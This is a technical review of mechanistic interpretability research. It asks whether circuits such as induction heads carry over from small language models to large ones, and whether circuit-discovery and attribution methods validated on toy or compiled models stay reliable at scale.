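Each sparse neuron's role was spread over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. Some mixing was inevitable because the dense layer had eight times fewer neurons, but it would still have been fairly readable if each dense neuron had taken over the work of just eight sparse ones. The two layers compute nearly the same function of the same stories, so the complexity of the text can't explain why the dense layer is so much harder to read. However, the dense layer learned by imitating the sparse one, and a layer trained to predict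 text might divide the work differently.

### Complex language or ordinary training

Even a network trained on a simple task can be disorderly. Draye and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer to add two-digit numbers, and its attention spread information about each digit over all the tokens. When they penalised attention connections during training, the model still gave the correct sum, and its attention pattern became easy to follow. For simple behaviours, then, much of the difficulty of reading a model comes from ordinary training.

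The evidence doesn't extend to complex behaviours. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a limit in November 2026. Better training methods might remove this limit. But Gao and colleagues also say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse weights would not be enough.

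Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and partly because the training methods leave many neurons unused. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way, but they hope for readable models up to the level of GPT-3.

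The two explanations are also connected. Ordinary training spreads a model's computation across many weights, and this probably helps the model in large part because language is so varied.

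## Do large models reuse the mechanisms of small ones?

If an ordinary language model is too tangled to take apart, researchers can study a smaller one and hope that what they learn carries over. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Large models reuse the mechanisms that researchers find in small ones.
2. Methods that work where researchers know the right answer also work where they don't.
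3. The tasks that researchers study are typical of what language models do.

If the first premise is true, a circuit found in a small model is evidence about a large one. If only the second is true, small models are still good for testing methods. The third determines how much of a language model's behaviour either kind of result applies to.

The first premise is a form of universality, the hypothesis that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on how universality would affect research. If it were true in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue features once, as chemists catalogued the elements in the periodic table. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and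 "hope they stop changing every year".

### What counts as the same mechanism

Two models can't share a mechanism in the sense of using the same numbered head. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
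- Positional: they sit at a similar depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Only the first is strictly necessary, in Trott's view, but a match on several makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same.

Trott applied two of these criteria to heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs per size with different random seeds. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their depth varied much more than their timing, even between runs of the same size. The curves showing how strongly the heads attended to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise at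 about the same step will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

A large model could reuse a small model's mechanisms in at least three senses. It might have the same components, such as an attention head that does a particular job at a particular depth. It might run the same algorithm, with the same steps in the same order, but use different heads. Or it might share only a general strategy, such as finding an earlier match and copying what followed it. In the first case, a researcher could transfer a circuit diagram from one model to the other, but in the last they would have only a hint of what to look for.

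### How an induction head works

The best-known candidate for a universal mechanism is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Take the text "violet anchor soup violet". These words rarely follow one another, so memorised word pairs don't help, but a model can predict "anchor" because "anchor" followed "violet" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers make this prediction together:

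1. At "anchor", a previous-token head attends one position back and copies "violet" into the residual stream. The stream at "anchor" now also contains information about the word before it. In the same way, the stream at "soup" gains information about "anchor".
2. At the second "violet", the induction head computes a query from the current word. Its keys come from the information that the first head copied, so the query matches the key at "anchor", the one word that came after "violet".
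3. The induction head copies "anchor" to the last position, which raises the logit of "anchor".

If the model then writes "anchor", the same steps predict "soup". The heads don't store particular words, so they also work on sequences that never occurred in training.

This takes two layers, because an ordinary one-layer model has no earlier head to copy information about "violet" into the key at "anchor". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs, where they could work out the mechanism from the weights.

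### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 transformers. Analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, so they used a behavioural test. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. They then looked for heads that attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and that make the model more likely to predict that token next. A head that passes this test in a large model may or may not use the two-step mechanism above.

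"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The paper measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

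Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement, since something else could have changed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's work, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models did then learn in context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. In small models, the researchers also ablated the heads directly. Without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. With MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive that induction heads were the main source.

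"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" contains no ablations for its largest models, so its evidence there is mostly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the paper's test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These heads seem to match meanings as well as exact tokens, but a few examples can't establish how much of in-context learning works this way.

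Crosbie and Shutova later supplied some of the missing ablations in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). When they ablated a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. On language tasks, the ablated models gained little from the examples in the prompt.

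In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested literal copying in models from 124 million parameters up to OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Removing between 3 and 11 heads nearly eliminated copying in every model. Removing the main previous-token heads had a similar effect in the three largest models, as the two-step mechanism predicts. But those three models were poor at the task even when intact. OLMo 1B got 1% of 2,000 sequences right, so the ablation reduced its score from 20 correct answers to one. Removing random heads from the same layers also had erratic effects in Pythia 1B. Across eight random sets, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28%, compared with 4% for the intact model.

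Induction heads recur across a wide range of model sizes and in several model families, and there is some causal evidence that the two-step algorithm recurs with them.

### The same heads with a different role

A mechanism from small models can also exist in a large model but matter less there. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find the function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and inserted that average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

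They ablated both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten worked examples in the prompt. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both kinds, but induction heads tended to score fairly high as function vector heads and vice versa, so when they ablated one kind, they spared the strongest heads of the other. In the smallest model, ablating either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

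On this evidence, earlier ablations may have attributed the effects of heads that do both jobs to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt apply this criticism to Crosbie and Shutova's study, but it may not apply to the study's abstract pattern tasks, which are closer to what induction heads do.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from differing definitions of in-context learning. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads may help a large model repeat a surname in a long document but contribute little when it has to infer a task from ten examples.

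Yin and Steinhardt also followed the Pythia models through training. Induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. The simpler mechanism may help models develop the more complex one. If so, researchers who studied a very small model, or a larger one early in training, would find a real mechanism but overestimate its importance in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

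### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide the most direct evidence that algorithms recur. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were:

- indirect object identification, or choosing the name that has appeared only once;
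- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- making a verb agree with its subject;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The heads in these circuits kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model's performance held steady. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the indirect-object circuit in the final Pythia-160M model, then measured how much each of its three steps mattered earlier in training and in larger models. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed.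 The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that copy the name. It did not shift sharply when individual heads changed function.

This is good evidence that the main steps persist between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. It doesn't show that they are the whole algorithm in the larger models, since with a ratio of 50%, other heads could have different roles. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacks. Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9. Xu's induction circuits did not grow with model size, but Xu counted only heads that attend strongly to one position, whereas Tigges and colleagues counted everything needed for 80% of the performance.

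When a small model and a large one use different heads for the same task, scale needn't be the cause. Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, and each version learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one version, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers barely changed it. A second version relied on heads in both the first layer and the last two. If two versions of one small model can differ this much, we shouldn't expect a large model to reproduce a small one's circuit head by head.

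The case for shared algorithms is weaker between model families. In Pythia, some heads help predict indirect objects by lowering the logit of the wrong name, as in Adhikari's two-head model, while the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name. Xu also reports, from a companion study, that the attention patterns with the largest causal effect on such tasks differ between Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, although the three have similar numbers of active parameters.

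Much of the evidence for consistency comes from the Pythia models, which share an architecture and a training set. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks first, so models that see the same data would develop the same components at similar times. They warn that more complex tasks, which allow more algorithms, might give different results.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

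If mechanisms carry over, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* with models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The six tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, subtraction and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

They first gave every attention head and MLP in the small model a score for its importance to a task. Llama-3 1B has 528 such components and Llama-3 3B has 700. A learned matrix W, with 528 rows and 700 columns, converts the small model's list of scores, s, into predicted scores for the large one:

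predicted scores = sW

A further function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the large model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which they had changed the information relevant to the task. They then mixed the two activations of each component:

mixed activation = m · normal + (1 − m) · corrupted

Training adjusted W so that the mixed run gave nearly the same output as the normal run, while a penalty kept most values of m low. In the hardest test, W was trained on five tasks and then used to predict the circuit for the sixth.

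Each prediction's score is its average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. An untrained matrix scores about 0.25. The predictions are compared with circuits that researchers find by scoring the large model's components directly.

| Models | Predicted from the smaller model | Found directly in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
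| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the prediction beats the direct method, but the direct method scored only 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, no better than an untrained matrix. For Llama-3 8B, the direct method worked much better. The prediction from the 1B model was about as good as the one in the first row, but well short of the direct method. For Qwen-2.5, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models may distribute their computations more widely, and that the importance scores may be noisier in Qwen.

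They also checked whether the predictions depend on the small model, since W might have learned only which of the large model's components matter for most tasks. Shuffling the small model's scores before applying W lowered the average for Llama-3 1B to 3B from 0.44 to about 0.30, so the small model does supply information. It supplies less on some tasks than others. On the easier of two sets of science questions, shuffling lowered the figure only from 0.47 to 0.40.

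GPT-2 is a useful further test because its indirect-object circuit is well studied. On that task in GPT-2 medium, the direct method scored 1.42, while the prediction from GPT-2 small scored 0.25, the same as an untrained matrix. Knowing which components matter in GPT-2 small therefore didn't help find the important ones in GPT-2 medium. The two models could still use the same algorithm, since the method predicts which components matter and not what they do.

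### Behaviours that small models lack

A small model can't contain the mechanism for something it doesn't do. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already have settled on a word like "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the models in between improved with size.

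The failures can occur even when a model is able to work out what comes next. In a similar task about counting, models below 14B could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activate other features that favour the article "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Even the 4B and 8B models improved sharply when such features were multiplied by five in cases they had got wrong. These models therefore contain part of the mechanism, but when they fail, far fewer of the relevant features are active. The smallest models seldom have any active.

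A researcher could therefore learn something about planning from the 4B model, but not much from the 0.6B one. Even 14 billion parameters are too few for longer plans. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", picks "rabbit" as the rhyme early and writes the next line to lead up to it. Qwen-3 14B usually finds a rhyme too, but Hanna and Ameisen saw little sign that the model shapes the rest of the line to fit it.

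Features may also differ with scale. In the Spanish version of the task, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la", Qwen-3's features for the planned word respond to the English word. This suggests that the model represents some concepts in a form that several languages share. Training on a single language would not push a toy language model to develop such features. But Hanna and Ameisen did not measure how this sharing changes as models grow.

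### How much a shared motif tells a researcher

Hanna and Ameisen found that even within one model, planning uses different circuits for articles and rhymes. The successful cases share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate later features that prepare for it. They also note that circuits for questions that take several steps of reasoning look similar in Gemma-2 2B and in Claude, a far larger model from another company. That is encouraging, but the comparison is based on circuit diagrams, and similar diagrams can represent different computations.

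The evidence for the first premise is therefore strongest for motifs and for a few kinds of component, such as induction heads. It is fairly good for whole algorithms when the task is simple and the models belong to one family, and poor for circuits copied part by part. Researchers can use a small model to form a hypothesis about a larger one, but they then have to test it in the larger model.

Arithmetic shows that a hypothesis drawn from a small model can mislead. Like the small network trained on modular addition, GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B place numbers on circles. But Llama doesn't add months on a circle of twelve, although the small network would lead one to expect it.

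## Do methods that work on small models work on large ones?

To test for a small model's mechanism in a larger model, researchers need methods they can trust in the larger one. The second premise is that methods that work when researchers know the right answer also work when they don't. The best support for this premise comes from models whose circuits researchers chose in advance, so they can check whether a method's output is correct.

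### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP's instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

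One of their programs outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else, and an attention head averages these values over the text so far. For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the MLP's result and one for the head's. Another program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. A later attention layer then moves the number there.

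Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and separate, perpendicular directions for every variable, so nothing is in superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The first program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. The sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model stored the place in the list as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible place, so the program no longer described exactly how the model sorted.

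Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method.

### Trained models with known circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to get both realism and a known answer. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to follow compiled programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the new model, and training then had three goals:

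1. The model should give the right output.
2. When the researchers replace the activation of an assigned part with its value from another input, the output should change as the program's would.
3. When they do the same to any other part, the output should not change.

Models trained without the third goal also gave the right answers, but parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. The 16 models in the main evaluation, which were trained with it, passed both replacement tests on every validation input, and their weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained models. Still, some parts outside the circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero. They take this as a possible sign that the circuits are "not entirely true", although they also consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

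They used these 16 models to compare five ways of finding circuits. One, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts it can switch off. ACDC clearly did better than subnetwork probing on these models, whose circuits are known. Earlier comparisons, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

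Testing every connection takes a long time, so other methods estimate the effect of patching from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a very small change in an activation:

estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) × gradient

This is called attribution patching, and it fails when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the output equals an activation up to 1 and then stays flat. Patching the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradients at several points between 2 and 0. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the change in activation, −2, gives the correct effect, −1.

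Plain attribution patching did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' models, while the version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. But the researchers noticed that these models had very small gradients, possibly because of their unusual training, so plain attribution patching may do better in ordinary models.

### The same methods on both kinds of model

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran several methods on a model with a known indirect-object circuit and on four pretrained language models. For the known circuit, they measured how reliably each method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The pretrained models have no known circuit, so they built circuits of ten sizes from each method's ranking and measured the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, where 0 is a perfect score.

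| Method, on indirect objects | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
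| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Gupta and colleagues argued that a method that can't find the circuits in their models won't give faithful results in leading language models. Exact patching is a counterexample, at least for GPT-2 small, where it had the best score despite doing worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain some of its failures. It also tests each connection separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many together.

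Information flow routes failed in the opposite way. This method looks for connections where one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, without intervening on the model. It did as well as integrated gradients on the known circuit, but the circuits it found in Llama were worse than random ones. So a method that works on a small model with a known circuit may not work on a large one.

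Attribution patching did well on both, especially with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP, the faster substitute for integrated gradients that they used to choose neurons, also works well on this benchmark's Llama tasks. These results are encouraging for the premise, but a good score on pretrained models is easier to get than it looks. Half of the score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model's connections, so a score of 0.01 doesn't show that a very small circuit is enough.

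Some newer methods come close to a perfect score on known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on models with known circuits to predict the circuits of unseen models. Its median score on 16 unseen cases was 0.946, and another method they adapted reached 0.950. They limit their conclusions to artificial models of this kind and know of no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

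The closest substitute for a known correct circuit is the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of search method and metric find different parts of this circuit, and that none finds all of it. Wang's circuit also has gaps, so when a search result differs from it, either could be wrong.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

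*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. They couldn't use a smaller model from the same family instead. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the largest got 68%. The smaller model did slightly better, at 32%, when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter.

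Because the final residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each of the 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs directly raised the correct letter's logit. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly switched its answer to the correct letter for the first question. These methods worked without major changes on a model roughly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

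The most interesting of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which work together with earlier ones:

1. Earlier heads copy information from the text of the right answer to the last token.
2. A correct letter head uses this information as its query. Its keys, at the four letters, indicate which option each letter labels.
3. The head attends to the matching letter and copies it to the output.

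Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys represent. They could reduce both to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance on ordinary questions. The keys for the four letters form a tetrahedron in this space, and the query points towards the corner for the correct letter. They guessed that the corners stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

The heads use something like an item's place in the list, but also something specific to the usual letters. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

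Much of the rest is unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually, and the researchers found no satisfying reason why. They treated each of the 13 MLPs as a single unit, although most favoured just one or two letters. They deliberately did not study how the model works out which answer is right, and they describe the rest of the circuit as "still undiscovered". They also used only six subjects, all subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well.

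Later experiments by Mueller and colleagues support part of the account in other models. They proposed that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. To test this, they used distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions that should change the answer in a predicted way when patched. On easy science questions, patching the position directions gave the predicted answer up to 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. Some patches came from questions with random letters as labels, so position seems to be partly separate from the letters in these models too.

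### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Chinchilla study, the MLPs remained largely opaque. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a more readable "replacement model", in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. Anthropic's researchers used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

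The 18-layer model and its best replacement agreed on only about half of the prompts, but these excluded any that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. It was still too low for the replacement model to explain the original directly, so they adjust it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights, the scaling factors of its normalisation steps and its MLP outputs.
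2. They freeze attention and normalisation in the replacement model at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version.
4. They calculate how strongly each feature influences later features and the output, and remove the parts of the graph that matter least.

After the third step, the adjusted model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. Freezing also makes the direct influence between features linear. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight w, it adds aₛ × w to the input of t, and the total input is the sum of all such contributions. Removing the least important parts of the graph typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens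 of thousands of connections.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right places. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

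Leaving out how the model determines where to attend is a serious omission, because this is often the main part of a mechanism. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. A graph with frozen attention would show that "Mary" reached the output, but not why the model output "Mary" rather than "John". Chinchilla's correct letter heads also select an answer through attention.

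The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that leads back to one ends there without an explanation. They also force the two models' outputs to match, so the match is not evidence that the models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. They therefore test each graph by changing the strength of features in the original model. The results generally agree with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

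Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so other teams might arrive at a different figure. The published examples are successes, and even for these Anthropic says the method shows only "a part of what happens" inside Claude.

Later work has made the method easier to use. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) builds graphs for Google's open Gemma-2-2B with a public set of about 2.5 million features. A language model writes four or five variations of each prompt, with the same structure but different content, to help identify what the features respond to. The method still freezes attention. Barez and colleagues list the "proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

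### Simplified models on new data

Work on small models had already shown that a simplified version of a model can mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the directions along which its keys and queries varied most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets.

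On new arrangements of brackets, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. A researcher who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original generalises. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version matched the original well on new arrangements. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. A researcher who relied on this version would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

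They repeated the first test with four-layer models trained on Java functions, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, because predicting brackets and names requires attending to one exact place. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not noticeably lower on more deeply nested Java code.

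Friedman and colleagues studied small models and note that their results may not extend to large ones. But the Chinchilla study found a similar failure in a model with 70 billion parameters. The study's three-dimensional keys and queries worked on the usual letters but only partly on random ones. The warning applies most directly to methods that fit a simpler description to a sample of activations, such as PCA and sparse autoencoders. Such descriptions can still be useful, but researchers should test them on data unlike the data they were fitted to.

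### The compressed-computation dispute

Researchers can also be wrong about a small model they designed themselves. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which would be an example of computation in superposition. A network that simply computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The trained network did better than that when few inputs were active at once. It also responded to all 100 inputs about equally and spread the computation for each over several neurons.

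Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlap slightly, so each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons can reduce the loss by correcting the leaks as well as by computing the ReLU functions. The task is therefore equivalent to learning

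y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the correction for the leaks. To find out which part of the task produced the advantage, Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with different versions of M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. When they took a network that had learned with the leaks and continued training it without them, its loss immediately returned to the simple strategy's level. Making M larger increased the advantage, up to a limit. The neurons also mostly read and wrote along about 50 directions that M favours, and largely ignored the rest.

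This is strong evidence that the original network doesn't show computation in superposition, but it doesn't fully explain the network. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M alone, and it beat the simple strategy but not the trained network. They didn't calculate how well the simple strategy would do if adapted to the leaks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

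The result doesn't show that computation in superposition is impossible or that language models don't use it. Neither Hänni and colleagues' mathematical constructions nor the earlier experiment with absolute values depends on this network. But researchers use networks like this one to test their methods. If they are wrong about what such a network computes, they may reject a method that describes it correctly or accept one that returns the wrong answer they expected.

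### Which methods carried over

This evidence suggests that methods developed on small models are better at finding the important components of large models than at explaining what those components do. Activation patching, measuring direct effects on the logits and inspecting attention patterns all worked on Chinchilla with little change. But they are among the least ambitious methods, since they don't require a description of what each component represents.

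Searching for whole circuits required more adaptation. Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every connection, which is impractical in a large model, so researchers now estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates worked well in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest in Mueller and colleagues' comparison. Tracing computations through the MLPs required the most change. Researchers had to substitute another component for the MLPs, freeze attention, add error terms and build a new graph for every prompt.

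Researchers read a general mechanism for modular addition from a small model's weights, but this approach has mostly failed on language models. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to study their transcoders' weights without choosing a prompt, interference often made the connections hard to interpret. They succeeded with the addition of small numbers, a task for which they could list the inputs and already knew the answers.

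Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still produce recognisable features in large models, but they have done poorly in practical tests. When Mueller and colleagues used them to locate variables such as the position of the right answer, SAE features were no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search did best overall, but a researcher must propose the variable first. Even then, its predictions about carrying the one in two-digit addition were right at most 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. The fault may lie in the hypothesis rather than the method, since Llama seems to add using periodic functions instead of the procedure taught in school.

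## Are the tasks studied typical of what language models do?

Even a perfectly reliable method explains only the behaviours that researchers apply it to. The third premise is that these behaviours are typical of what language models do, but researchers don't choose them at random. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), they usually start by picking a clearly defined behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a way to score it. A vaguer behaviour would probably involve a mixture of circuits and be harder to interpret. Researchers have explained how a model does modular addition on all its inputs, but the paper describes doing this for a language model as intractable for now.

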